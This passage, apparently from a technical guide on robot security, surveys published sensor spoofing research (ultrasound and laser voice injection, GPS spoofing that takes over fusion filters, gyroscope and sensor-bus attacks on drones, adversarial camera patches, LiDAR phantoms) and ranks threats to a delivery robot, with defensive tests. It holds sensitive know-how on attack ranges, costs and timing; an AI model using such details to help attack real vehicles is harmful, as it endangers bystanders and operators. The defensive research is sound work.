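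How much harm an attack does depends largely on where the robot is and what it is doing. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, note that a manipulation can be harmless in one situation and hazardous in another, depending on factors such as viewpoint, lighting and the layout of objects. Ma and colleagues make a similar point about actions. A false reading that stops the delivery robot on a wide pavement makes a parcel late, but one that stops it halfway across a road leaves it in traffic. To time an attack, an attacker only has to follow the robot and watch it. An attacker who puts a misleading board beside a driveway does not need to follow the robot, because any robot that reads the board is already where a wrong decision is dangerous.

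Attackers also need to find out whether an attempt worked. Xiao and colleagues explain that outsiders usually cannot see the sensor's readings, so they look for indirect signs, such as indicator lights or a change in behaviour. Anyone on the street, including an attacker, can see the delivery robot stop or turn.

An engineer should assume that a determined attacker knows the hardware and the fusion software, and can make good guesses about the rest. Secrecy still helps somewhat, because an attacker who knows less will need more attempts, and failed attempts may show up in the logs.

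### Signals a sensor was not designed to measure

Encryption can protect data on its way from a sensor to the robot's computer, but not the earlier step in which the sensor converts a physical quantity into an electrical one. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) points out that this conversion cannot be authenticated. For example, a microphone with perfect encryption would still encrypt an attacker's words.

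Xiao and colleagues divide the hardware weaknesses in this step into two classes. An *out-of-range* weakness involves a signal of the right physical kind that is too strong for the sensor's design or outside its intended frequencies. An example is a microphone that responds to ultrasound. The output of an ideal microphone would be proportional to the sound pressure x, but a real one adds a small squared term, so its output is roughly

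a₁x + a₂x²

Suppose x contains two tones, with frequencies f₁ and f₂, both too high for people to hear. The squared term then includes a tone at f₁ − f₂, which can fall within the range of speech. Speech carried on ultrasound can therefore appear in the recording as ordinary speech, although nobody nearby heard it.

A *cross-field* weakness makes a sensor respond to a kind of physical signal it was not designed to measure. For example, a microphone can respond to a laser beam whose brightness varies with the sound of a spoken command. The light heats part of the microphone, causing movement that the microphone records as sound. Another example is the sensitivity of gyroscopes to sound.

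Datasheets rarely mention either weakness. Xiao and colleagues explain that manufacturers mainly test accuracy, using signals of the intended kind and range, and that standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only some frequencies. Mounting a sensor can also introduce new resonances that change how it responds, so engineers should test sensors in the finished robot as well as on the bench. Not every accidental response needs a remedy. Ordinary radio interference rarely succeeds against the microscopic moving parts in inertial sensors, probably because the parts are too small to pick it up efficiently.

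These two classes do not cover false GPS signals or false laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR. Both attacks use the kind of signal the sensor is designed to receive, so neither depends on an accidental response. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude both from their survey, and Xiao and colleagues exclude LiDAR spoofing. A robot could pass every test for out-of-range and cross-field weaknesses and still accept a false position.

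If the delivery robot obeys "stop" from any passer-by, an attacker can shout it. Sending a command by ultrasound or light mainly conceals it, which matters more for a command that would make bystanders intervene if they heard it, such as "follow me". Checking who is speaking helps against shouted, ultrasonic and light-based commands. Xiao and colleagues report that replayed commands sent by ultrasound cannot easily pass automatic speaker verification.

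### Distance, cost and equipment

Xiao and colleagues rate each hardware attack by what the attacker must know about the sensor, the greatest distance at which the attack has worked, and the cost and size of the equipment. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) give similar ratings for attacks on GPS, LiDAR and cameras in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*. The table combines the two surveys.

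| Attack | Greatest reported distance | Equipment cost | Main obstacle | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech carried by ultrasound | About 20 m | Usually under $1,000 | Longer range needs bulkier equipment | Xiao and colleagues |
| Speech carried by laser | 25 m | Usually $1,000 to $5,000 | Steady aim, often from a tripod | Xiao and colleagues |
| Laser that blinds a camera or LiDAR | Over 10 m | Can be under $100 | Steady aim; it disables the sensor but does not deceive it | Xiao and colleagues |
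| Radio interference with sensor wiring | Usually very short | Often over $5,000 | Finding the frequency to which the wiring responds | Xiao and colleagues |
| Sound against inertial sensors | About 38 m | $100 to $1,000 | Finding the resonant frequency; the sound is loud | Xu and colleagues |
| False GPS signals | 40 m | From a few hundred dollars | Making the receiver switch to the false signal | Xu and colleagues |
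| False laser pulses into a LiDAR | Up to the LiDAR's own range, commonly 100 m | Over $1,000 | Precise timing and large equipment | Xu and colleagues |
| Stickers that mislead a camera | Over 5 m | Under $100 | The sticker is visible | Xu and colleagues |

Ultrasound attacks rank as practical partly because almost all microphones are vulnerable to them, so an attacker does not need to know the microphone's model. Radio interference and sound attacks on inertial sensors both require the attacker to take measurements of the target or an identical device.

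The surveys give different ranges for attacks on inertial sensors. Xiao and colleagues put the greatest demonstrated distance at 7.7 metres. Xu and colleagues cite 38 metres, but that would require powerful long-range loudspeakers, which would attract attention on a busy pavement. For the delivery robot, 7.7 metres therefore seems the better guide to how far an unnoticed attack could reach.

The best values reported for an attack may also come from different experiments. One team might achieve a long range with heavy equipment while another builds a cheap device that works only up close. A reader who combines the two results could infer a cheap long-range attack that nobody has demonstrated. Xiao and colleagues find such a trade-off between range and portability in ultrasound attacks.

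Research on spoofing robotic vehicles has concentrated on cars. Of the 48 works Xu and colleagues count, 38 target autonomous vehicles, and far fewer target drones or automated guided vehicles. A pavement robot is easier to reach than a car because it moves slowly. If an attacker beside the route has a GPS transmitter with a range of 40 metres, a robot moving at 1.4 metres per second takes 57 seconds to pass through the 80 metres of coverage. A car at 50 kilometres per hour would take less than 6 seconds. If the robot's GPS receiver supplies one fix per second and accepts the false signal quickly, its filter could process more than 50 false fixes. In the earlier example with a weight of one fifth, ten false fixes moved the estimate by 1.8 metres.

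Another group of attacks works through the charging cable, so the attacker does not need to be close to the robot. Interference sent along the cable can travel more than 10 metres and disturb sensors through the robot's power supply. Xiao and colleagues warn that duplicate sensors do not help against this, since the signal can reach all of them. An engineer who considers only attacks on the street would miss those made through the charging socket at the depot.

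### Repeating published attacks

A successful experiment shows that an attack can work, but not how often its conditions occur. Kim and colleagues studied this by trying to repeat 12 known attacks on drones and other robotic vehicles. The 12 covered six types, including GPS spoofing and aiming sound at inertial sensors, each in two versions. One version matched earlier demonstrations, and the other assumed a worst case in which the attacker had overcome the known obstacles and could, for example, disturb every inertial unit at once.

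In a preliminary study, researchers could not reproduce six of 12 attacks. In one outdoor test of GPS spoofing, they followed the published steps with affordable equipment, but the vehicle's estimated position did not move away from its true position.

They then built RVProber, a tool that simulates attacks while varying the strength, duration, start time and pattern of the false readings. It also searches for the conditions each attack needs in the vehicle's hardware, software and surroundings. Each attack needed 4.4 types of condition on average, many of which the original papers had not reported. Once the researchers met these conditions and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded.

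Attacks would be impractical if conditions like these were rare, so Kim and colleagues checked 30,059 logs from ArduPilot and PX4 users. An average of 57% of the configurations met the conditions for each attack. The individual conditions must therefore be fairly common. For example, if an attack needed four independent conditions, each would have to hold on about 87% of vehicles for all four to hold on 57%.

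Checking the delivery robot against the conditions for each attack would be more informative than applying the 57% to it. The 57% is an average, and in a fleet of robots with identical settings, either all or none may meet the conditions for an attack. The logs also come from users of two autopilots, not from delivery companies, and half of the 12 attacks are worst cases that nobody has demonstrated in a physical experiment. The percentage doesn't measure how likely someone is to attack a vehicle, or how likely an attempt is to succeed.

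Kim and colleagues reported ten of the attacks to the developers of three open-source autopilots, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. Some developers replied that other hardware or better settings would stop the attacks, and others that sensor security was a job for hardware designers. Half of the attacks failed at first, which supports the developers' view that they are difficult. But the study undermines the conclusion that software needs no protection, since four attacks worked because of design flaws in the fail-safe logic, the rules meant to protect a vehicle when something goes wrong.

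Even a successful false reading may not cause harm, because it still has to get through the rest of the robot's software. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and maps the steps from false signal to physical result, along with the conditions each step requires. Its example is an attack that uses false LiDAR points to make a self-driving car brake for a vehicle that is not there. The direct route requires the false vehicle to appear very close, but creating one within 5 metres is difficult against modern LiDAR and robust detection software. The attacker could instead create a false moving vehicle further away and maintain it over many scans. The car might then brake because its prediction software predicts a collision.

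Two experts drew each map separately and then settled their differences, so a map shows a route they judged plausible, not a measured success rate. It can still prevent a false sense of security. For example, the delivery robot stops its wheels when the LiDAR detects something within a metre, and an attacker may find it hard to trigger this rule with false points. But if the robot also predicts where distant vehicles are going, false points further away might be enough to make it wait.

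### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted in 2019 that researchers had publicly demonstrated out-of-range and cross-field attacks only in laboratories. Xiao and colleagues still caution that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attacker, which may exaggerate how practical the attacks are.

Experiments on commercial products give stronger evidence. Among the studies that Xu and colleagues review, GPS spoofing could make DJI drones land because they appeared to be in a no-fly zone. It could also send them to the wrong place when they tried to return home. Another team used inaudible voice commands to operate some functions of an Audi, including its navigation. These research demonstrations show that products on sale were vulnerable, but not how often criminals attempt such attacks.

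*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes itself as the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems. Earlier results on research models were therefore weak evidence of how the systems in production cars would respond to camera attacks.

Aircraft and ships regularly report GPS interference near conflict zones, but those reports are a poor guide to the risk on a city pavement. An aircraft at high altitude can receive signals from transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while buildings block many of those signals at street level. Someone who jams GPS for another purpose can also interfere with a robot without knowing anything about it.

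An operator can collect more relevant figures from its own fleet. Kim and colleagues mention GPS receivers that warn of drastic changes in signal level. If every delivery robot logged the time and place of these warnings, the operator could calculate the number of warnings per hundred kilometres on each route. Warnings from several robots at one corner would suggest local interference, while repeated warnings from one robot in many places would suggest a faulty receiver. The count would probably miss careful spoofing that avoids sudden changes, so a low count would not rule out spoofing.

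### Ranking three threats to the delivery robot

The engineer can now add attackers to the trust map. The table compares three threats to the robot described in that map. The robot's planner receives the full text of signs and has no rule limiting what a sign can make it do.

| Rank | Threat | Knowledge | Access | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A misleading board beside a driveway | That the planner reads signs, and roughly how it responds to them | A few minutes on the pavement, without electronics | The robot moves into the path of a car |
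| 2 | False GPS signals in the open square | The robot's route, and that its LiDAR has little to match there | A transmitter within tens of metres for up to a minute | The robot leaves its route, loses its parcel or enters a road |
| 3 | Sound aimed at the inertial unit | The sensor model and its resonant frequency | Loud equipment within a few metres | The robot swerves or stops |

The board comes first because access is easy and the harm is serious. It also works at a fixed place, so the attacker does not have to follow the robot. The LiDAR stop rule reduces the danger, but a fast car could cover the last few metres before the robot gets out of the way.

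GPS spoofing requires more equipment and a more carefully chosen location. The camera may keep the robot on the pavement even when its GPS position is wrong, as the learned controller in Atlanta often did. Theft is probably a more realistic aim than steering the robot off the pavement, because the robot may stop and unlock its lid when its spoofed position matches the customer's address.

The inertial unit ranks last even though it strongly affects the heading estimate everywhere. Attacking it requires the most specific knowledge, the sound may be obvious to passers-by, and the wheel encoders can show that a reported turn never happened. The unit would rank higher if the robot relied on it to balance, as a two-wheeled model might, because a false reading could then make the robot fall.

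The order depends on this design. If the manufacturer stopped sign text from overriding the rule about waiting for vehicles, the board could do little more than delay or divert the robot, and GPS spoofing would become the most serious of the three.

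## Checking estimates of position and motion

A false GPS position has to outweigh the readings from the other sensors in the delivery robot's position filter, and many engineers have regarded this as a practical defence against GPS spoofing. Researchers have since tested filters that estimate orientation, the position of cars and the flight of drones. They found that combining sensors often limits the damage, but under some conditions one false input can determine the result.

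### Orientation from three sensors

Many vehicles estimate their orientation from a gyroscope, an accelerometer and a magnetometer. The gyroscope measures how fast the vehicle is turning, the accelerometer measures tilt by sensing the direction of gravity, and the magnetometer senses north. A filter adds up the gyroscope's readings and uses the other two sensors to correct the resulting drift.

Nashimoto, Suzuki and others studied such filters in *Sensor CON-Fusion* (2018) and found that one spoofed sensor can corrupt a tilt estimate. But according to Han and Kim's *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion* (2026), the same work showed that when noise is low, the filter gives the accelerometer and magnetometer so much weight that it suppresses an attack on the gyroscope alone.

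To see why, suppose a filter updates its tilt estimate 100 times a second, and each update removes 2% of the gap between the estimate and the accelerometer's measurement. The vehicle is level, but false gyroscope readings indicate that it is tilting at 1 degree per second. Each update then adds 0.01 degrees of error and removes 2% of the total, so the error levels off at about half a degree. If vibration makes the accelerometer noisy and the filter reduces its correction to 0.2%, the error levels off at about 5 degrees.

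Now suppose the gyroscope is correct and the accelerometer is wrong by 5 degrees. The estimate ends up 5 degrees off at either setting, but takes longer to get there with the smaller correction. The filter uses the accelerometer as the reference for correcting everything else, so the accelerometer's full error passes into the estimate. GPS has the same role in many position filters.

### How correct LiDAR readings become outliers

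Shen and colleagues examined this problem in Baidu's Apollo software, whose position filter had an error of about 5 centimetres in Baidu's road tests. In this kind of self-driving car, the cameras and LiDAR detect obstacles, but only the position estimate shows whether the car is in its lane. A car with a wrong position can therefore leave the road even if it detects every obstacle. On a local road, a sideways error of about 0.9 metres is enough for the car to leave the road, and an error of about 2.4 metres is enough for it to enter the oncoming lane.

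The researchers first measured how far false GPS readings could shift the position estimate. They divided a four-minute recording of a real drive into ten-second windows and searched each window for the ten false readings that would cause the largest error. In 71% of the windows, fusion kept the error below 50 centimetres even with the most damaging readings. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 7.6 centimetres.

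The error exceeded 2 metres in 14% of the windows from the real drive. In all of these windows it grew exponentially, much as it did when the researchers removed LiDAR and left GPS as the only source of position. The filter's logs showed the take-over effect, in which the filter rejects correct LiDAR readings as outliers.

An outlier gate can reject correct sensor readings because it measures their distance from the filter's own estimate. The filter has no access to the true position, so once false readings have moved the estimate, the correct readings look wrong.

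In the earlier example of the open square, one false GPS reading left the delivery robot's estimate 0.42 metres off and reduced P, the filter's stated variance, to 0.045 m². If P grows little between readings, a second false reading at the limit of the new gate adds 0.24 metres to the error, bringing it to 0.66 metres, and reduces P to 0.03 m². When the robot leaves the square, its LiDAR matches the shopfronts again with a variance of 0.01 m². The gate for LiDAR is √(3.841 × 0.04), or 0.39 metres, which is smaller than this error, so the filter rejects the correct position.

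If the LiDAR match had arrived after only one false reading, the gate would have been 0.46 metres wide. The filter would have accepted the match and removed about four fifths of the error. One more false reading causes a lockout instead of a quick recovery, because it increases the error and makes the filter more confident.

Shen and colleagues looked for the conditions that precede a take-over. The odds of one were about 21 times higher when the filter was very uncertain at the start, and about 12 times higher when the LiDAR software reported high uncertainty. They found no strong link between take-overs and the inertial readings, or the distance between the LiDAR position and the filter's estimate before the attack. The ratios come from a single drive and may not apply elsewhere, but the link with filter uncertainty fits the way the Kalman gain rises with that uncertainty.

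### FusionRipper's success rates and their conditions

In the FusionRipper attack, the attacker infers the filter's uncertainty by introducing a constant GPS error and watching the car from a following vehicle. If the car drifts noticeably from the centre of its lane, the filter is probably giving GPS more weight than usual. The attacker then increases the error rapidly.

The car drifts in the opposite direction to the false position. If GPS falsely shows the car too far left, the controller steers right to compensate. Someone investigating a delivery robot that veered right into the road might therefore find logs that show it too far left.

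The researchers tested the attack on recordings of six drives, one from Apollo and five from a Korean dataset. They started it at every possible moment in each recording and counted how often the error in the estimate grew large enough to send the vehicle off the road or into the oncoming lane. When the attack could last two minutes, at least 97% of attempts on every drive reached the error needed to leave the road, and at least 91.3% reached the error needed to enter the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average.

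Both rates come from the attack settings that worked best on each drive, which the researchers found by trying many combinations on the same recording. The best settings differed for all six drives. A real attacker would have to choose settings in advance, so the researchers also picked settings using four of the Korean drives and tested them on the fifth. The average success rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%. These are better estimates of what a prepared attacker could achieve, although preparing took an average of 42 practice trips in the same model of car.

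Other conditions made the attack harder than it might be in practice. The Korean recordings lacked the detailed map that Apollo's LiDAR software needs, so the researchers supplied perfect LiDAR positions instead. They also chose the three local drives on which the filter's estimates were least uncertain.

The researchers did not spoof a real car in any of the tests because of the cost and the law. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the position reported by the GPS receiver and could track the car precisely. The first assumption can fail, as it did in Kim and colleagues' outdoor test. Shen and colleagues did test how the car reacts to the false position. With Apollo's control software running, the success rates on Apollo's own drive were 97.0% and 93.9%, and in a full simulation the car hit a road barrier or a stop sign.

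On the same drive, they compared FusionRipper with simpler ways of falsifying GPS.

| False GPS readings, for up to two minutes | Car leaves the road | Car enters the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A constant error only | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| A growing error from the start | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| A constant error, then a growing one once the car drifts | 98.0% | 97.0% |

The success of the full attack depends on timing, so a useful test of this filter has to include false readings that respond to the vehicle's behaviour. Testing with only random errors would make the filter seem nearly immune.

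Two other filters were tested on the same recording. Both were general designs for robots or drones, with ordinary errors of 1.17 and 1.91 metres. With either filter, random false readings were enough to take the car off the road in more than 95% of trials. Shen and colleagues attribute this to instability in the filters and regard Apollo's as more representative of self-driving cars. But a delivery robot with a standard open-source filter and an inexpensive GPS receiver probably has more in common with the two general designs, so its manufacturer should not assume that it has the protection Apollo's filter provided in most windows.

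### Acceleration and turning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding that a vehicle's motion has little effect. In *The Ghost Navigator*, they repeated the two-stage attack on Apollo's filter but increased the GPS error when the car reached a certain speed, instead of waiting for it to drift. When the car was turning and accelerating at once, 16.7% of attempts caused a take-over. They argue that earlier studies missed the effect of motion by concentrating on sensor noise and considering few kinds of motion.

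Acceleration matters because a filter uses the vehicle's estimated orientation to interpret inertial readings. Suppose the heading estimate is 1 degree off while a car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The filter then calculates a false sideways acceleration of 0.035 metres per second squared. If nothing corrects it, the position estimate is about 0.4 metres off after 5 seconds. A car at constant speed does not have this particular problem, because it has no forward acceleration that the filter could partly mistake for sideways acceleration.

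Zhang and colleagues designed attacks for two situations, acceleration and fast cruising. Compared with the earlier method, FusionRipper, the attacks raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82% for forcing the vehicle off the road and from 45.5% to 73.5% for forcing it into the oncoming lane. The time needed to force the vehicle off the road was also more predictable, averaging 16.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, compared with 20.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds for FusionRipper.

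The rates for the earlier method are far below the 97% and 91.3% that Shen and colleagues reported, so the two studies evidently tested under different conditions. The improvement within the newer study is therefore more informative than a comparison between the two papers. It suggests that an attacker can choose when to attack by watching a vehicle's speed and turning, without following it in another car to measure its drift.

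An attacker may also be able to create that moment. Zhang and colleagues describe braking in front of a car to make it stop and accelerate again. Anyone can do the same to a delivery robot by stepping into its path. The robot moves at walking pace and so accelerates only briefly, which may make the effect much smaller than on a car, but it also stops and turns far more often. GPS tests should include restarts and sharp corners as well as long straight stretches.

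### Gyroscope errors that reach the motors first

The attacks on Apollo corrupt a filter's estimate. Han and Kim studied a route that partly bypasses the filter. In PX4 and ArduPilot, gyroscope readings go almost directly to the controller that keeps a drone stable. The controller uses them hundreds of times a second. The readings also go to the filter, which estimates the gyroscope's bias, or constant error, so that the software can subtract it. This correction depends on GPS data, which arrives much less often.

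A false gyroscope reading can therefore make the controller tilt the drone before the orientation filter detects the error, even if the filter would eventually suppress it. This makes Nashimoto's result for low noise less reassuring, because it concerned the filter on its own.

Han and Kim compared constant errors in the gyroscope and the accelerometer of a simulated PX4 drone hovering at 60 metres. They sized the two errors to have about the same physical effect in the first second, and ran 50 trials for each sensor.

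| Average result over 50 trials | False gyroscope | False accelerometer |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the filter's bias estimate began to change | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
| Greatest distance from the starting point | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time until the drone reached that distance | 49 s | 3 s |

The top row shows when the filter started to correct the error, but the drone raised no alarm then. The bottom row shows when displacement peaked, so recovery took longer than that. After 49 seconds the filter had enough information to counter the motion, but the drone was already about 400 metres away. The simulated GPS updated 20 times a second, compared with 5 to 10 on a typical real drone, so a real filter might respond later.

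The accelerometer error was easy to find because GPS also measures velocity. The filter could add up the accelerometer's readings, compare the result with the GPS velocity and attribute the difference to bias. The gyroscope error took longer to find because no other sensor on the drone measured the rate of turn. The filter could detect it only after the false rate had caused a tilt, the tilt had caused acceleration, and the acceleration had moved the drone far enough for GPS to show a discrepancy.

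This chain produces an error that starts small and grows quickly. If the gyroscope error is b radians per second, the tilt after t seconds is bt. The resulting sideways acceleration is about gbt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the displacement is

gbt³ / 6

This assumes that the tilt is small and that nothing corrects it. With an error of half a degree per second, the drone is 0.1 metres off after 2 seconds, 1.8 metres after 5 and 14 metres after 10. A GPS receiver with a typical error of 2 metres would show little of this drift during the first 5 seconds.

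A constant error eventually stops working because the filter starts to subtract it. Han and Kim therefore trained a neural network to keep changing the error as the filter adapted, aiming to steer the drone to a chosen place 220 metres away. The network brought the drone within 10 metres of the target horizontally in 85.1% of 1,200 simulated trials. The best hand-written strategy did so in 20.8% of trials, but was tested only 24 times. The trained network also worked on nine ArduPilot airframes without retraining, which supports the view that the weakness is in the shared design rather than one program's code.

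All seven flights with real drones reached the target area from about 52 metres away, which shows that a real drone responds to false gyroscope data as the simulation predicts. But in both simulation and flight, the researchers introduced the errors through a software message, and during the flights the network used the drone's own sensor data. Nobody has yet shown that an attacker could produce such finely controlled errors with sound or laser light while tracking the drone from the ground.

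PX4's built-in protection did little in the simulated trials. Its gyroscope fault check never triggered because the false readings stayed well below the threshold. Other failsafes triggered in 20.3% of successful attacks, for example because the position estimate had become invalid, and the drone began to land or return home. These failsafes cleared after an average of 2.1 seconds, and the attack continued. A failsafe that ends as soon as the readings look normal gives an attacker another chance, so it is safer to require an independent check of the robot's position before the robot resumes its task.

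The delivery robot is less exposed to gyroscope errors than a drone. It does not tilt when its gyroscope is wrong, and it drifts sideways more slowly. At 1.4 metres per second, a gyroscope error of half a degree per second moves it about 0.6 metres sideways after 10 seconds. Its wheel encoders can also reveal a false turn, but only if the software compares their readings directly with the gyroscope's. If the software uses the encoders only to measure distance, the robot is as unable to detect the false turn as the drone.

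### False data without a false signal

An attacker who can reach the wiring between a sensor and the robot's computer can interfere with the sensor without imitating a satellite or shaking a gyroscope. Erba and colleagues studied attacks that send messages over a drone's sensor bus, the shared connection through which the flight computer reads its sensors and changes their settings. Common bus designs do not check who sent a message, so one command can put an inertial unit into its power-saving mode or make it take readings less often. The change lasts after the attacker has gone.

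The attacker could gain access by planting a malicious component in the supply chain, or by using radio interference to alter a message on the bus. The researchers demonstrated the second method on a test bench, with the antenna 10 centimetres away. That distance is impractical against a moving delivery robot but not against one parked at a depot. A compromised replacement part may be the greater risk, because a technician would install it inside the robot.

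After receiving the power-saving command, some inertial units stopped sending data and others kept reporting a constant value. One model reported values outside its possible range, which ArduPilot accepted as genuine. The software then calculated that the vehicle was flipping over while it sat on a table. With another model, ArduPilot stopped estimating the vehicle's position and orientation, because that part of the program waits for new inertial data.

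Erba and colleagues then simulated the consequences in flight, with 11 trials for each type of false data and an attack lasting one second.

| What the flight software received | Detection | Outcome in all 11 trials |
|---|---|---|
| The last genuine reading, repeated | After 5.0 s on average | Emergency landing |
| A constant default value | After 1.2 s | Crash after 4.6 s |
| No data | None | Crash after 4.2 s |

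ArduPilot's failsafe missed only the missing-data case, which should be the easiest of the three to notice. The failsafe triggers when predictions and measurements differ greatly for more than a second. It may have missed this case because a filter that has stopped running produces no such differences. The simulation represented missing data as a very low reading rate, so the exact crash time is less certain than the failsafe's failure to trigger.

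The filter needs inertial data to make its predictions, so an attacker who cuts off data from the inertial unit can stop the process meant to check all the other sensors. Erba and colleagues report that these attacks can also push a drone more than 30 metres off course.

The delivery robot's engineer can test for this in a closed area by disconnecting the inertial unit while the robot is driving, then repeating its last reading, then sending a constant value. The robot should stop in all three cases. A separate timer should trigger the stop if no new data arrives, since the position filter may be stalled. Exactly repeated readings are also a useful warning, because readings from a working inertial unit almost always vary slightly.

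### What to look for in the robot's logs

The engineer can start by looking for periods of high uncertainty, adding the LiDAR software's reported uncertainty to the plots of the filter's variance along each route and marking the places where both are high. A route with low average uncertainty can still contain such periods. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose local drives with low average uncertainty, and these still had enough vulnerable moments for the attack to succeed. The engineer should also note how long each period lasts, since a longer one leaves time for more false readings.

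The logs should also show which sensor readings the filter rejects and which it accepts at the same time. It is suspicious if the filter repeatedly rejects LiDAR readings beside distinctive shopfronts, where matching normally works well, while accepting every GPS reading. This does not prove an attack, because the map may be out of date or a parked lorry may be hiding the shopfronts. The filter's own confidence cannot show which explanation is right, so the software should record the rejections as a disagreement between LiDAR and GPS, not simply as a LiDAR fault.

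To test for biases that the filter corrects slowly, the engineer can add a constant gyroscope error in simulation and measure how far the robot drifts before the filter corrects it. The drift should be smaller than the robot's distance from the kerb. If that distance is 0.5 metres, an uncorrected error of 1 degree per second takes the robot to the kerb in about 6.4 seconds at walking pace. The engineer should repeat the test in places without LiDAR matches, and with errors that change every second, because a filter may handle a constant error well and a changing one badly.

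Finally, the robot needs a way to tell, without relying on its estimated position, that it has left its path. Shen and colleagues suggest using cameras to detect lane markings. When they checked, Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its cameras, and Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, did not use it at all. A robot on a pavement could use a camera or LiDAR to detect the kerb instead. It has to find the kerb in the sensor data, because looking it up on a map at the estimated position would give the wrong result if that position were false.

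Such a check will sometimes be wrong, because kerbs disappear at driveways and the robot has to leave the pavement to cross a road. Attackers can also distort motion estimates from cameras. *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* describes an attack that caused position errors of up to 252 metres in drones that locate themselves by camera. Detecting kerbs is simpler than calculating position from images, but a kerb detector still needs its own tests.

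Even a perfect warning leaves the robot without a reliable position. Shen and colleagues point out that a car may then have to stop in a motorway lane because it cannot find the hard shoulder. They also warn that feeding another position source into the filter to correct the error creates a new fusion problem, which may be vulnerable to the same take-over. Stopping is easier for the delivery robot, which in most places can wait on the pavement and call for help. It cannot do this while crossing a road, so the check should run before it leaves the kerb.

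## Checking cameras, LiDAR and learned control models

The software that finds kerbs, cars and pedestrians in the delivery robot's sensor data is probably a neural network. It has no gain to log, and usually no outlier gate to limit the effect of one false reading. Two networks that do the same job with the same sensors can also rank the sensors differently.

### Camera patches against combined detectors

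Camera-only attacks by Cheng and colleagues undermine the assumption that a second sensor protects object detection. Engineers have often relied on this assumption because the LiDAR should still show the car if a printed pattern confuses the camera. The researchers used 375 frames from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real cars.

The six tested networks combine camera and LiDAR data early. Most convert the image and the LiDAR points into features, which are numbers describing parts of the scene, and merge these before detecting objects. There is therefore no separate LiDAR detection result that could override the camera's.

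The researchers tried a patch on the road, meant to hide everything near it, and a patch attached to a single object, meant to hide only that object. The table gives each detector's accuracy across the scene as mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. It also gives the detector's confidence that the target object was there.

| Detector | Accuracy, without and with a patch on the road | Confidence in the target, without and with a patch on it |
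|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824, 0.353 | 0.712, 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886, 0.553 | 0.714, 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758, 0.759 | 0.655, 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807, 0.808 | 0.658, 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850, 0.862 | 0.894, 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724, 0.716 | 0.734, 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519, 0.514 | 0.955, 0.095 |

The patch on the road worked against only two detectors, but the patch on the object worked against all of them. LiDAR helped a little. Confidence in the target fell by 79% on average in the six detectors that combined LiDAR with cameras, and by 90% in the one that used cameras alone. The effect also varied by kind of object. With a patch on the road, BEVFusion-PKU's score for barriers fell from 0.898 to 0.611, while its score for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242.

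A simplified detector shows why the camera's low average weight did not protect these networks. Suppose it adds 0.8 times a LiDAR score to 0.2 times a camera score and reports a car if the total is above 0.5. For a real car, both scores are usually about 0.9, so the total is also about 0.9. If the camera fails and its score drops to 0, the total is still about 0.72 and the detector reports the car. An engineer who tested the detector this way would conclude that the camera hardly matters.

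But training does not necessarily keep the camera score between 0 and 1. If a patch pushes it to −3, the total is 0.12 and the system no longer detects the car. A small weight limits the damage only if something also limits the size of the input, as an outlier gate does in a position filter. Real networks combine thousands of numbers in more complicated ways, but they can fail for the same reason.

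Evidence from physical tests is more limited. Cheng and colleagues photographed volunteers crossing a closed road, with and without a printed patch, and replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, in which pedestrians stood in similar positions. The patch lowered average confidence in the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. It therefore still worked after being printed and photographed, but the test did not include a LiDAR scan of the patched scene or a car driving through it. Software that tracks pedestrians across frames might still have stopped the car. Designing the patches also required access to each network's internals.

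### False obstacles in the LiDAR data

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) divides earlier attacks on LiDAR into jamming, false laser pulses and specially shaped objects. Jamming is usually easy to notice because the density of points changes abruptly, and it ends when the interference stops. The paper considers a different attack, in which a remote signal switches on malware inside the sensor after deployment. Fleet operators would need to check where their LiDAR units' firmware comes from, since no test of the robot's surroundings would reveal dormant malware.

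A mirror can create a false obstacle without any electronics. The LiDAR calculates positions as if its laser light travelled in a straight line, so it places a reflected object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes a defence that identifies and deletes these phantom points. One clue is their weak returns, which in the paper's real recordings were 0.14 to 0.17 times as strong as those from the background at the same distance.

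The researchers then tested MirrorGuard against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. They artificially brightened the phantom points so that this clue no longer worked. An undefended vehicle running Autoware stopped for the phantom. With the defence, it did not stop in any of 10 drives, because MirrorGuard still removed 98.63% of the phantom points using the remaining clues.

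A defence that deletes points could also delete a real obstacle, so another test placed a real object beside the phantom. A car as dark as the phantom kept all its points when the gap was 3 metres or more. Pedestrians often walk much closer than that to a shop window, so the delivery robot's engineer should test shorter gaps before the rule that stops the wheels uses data from such a filter.

### Interference with cameras and microphones

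When a VLA model controls a robot, each wrong movement changes the next image, so errors can build up. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the robot's sensors as a target in 29 of the 58 attacks it records.

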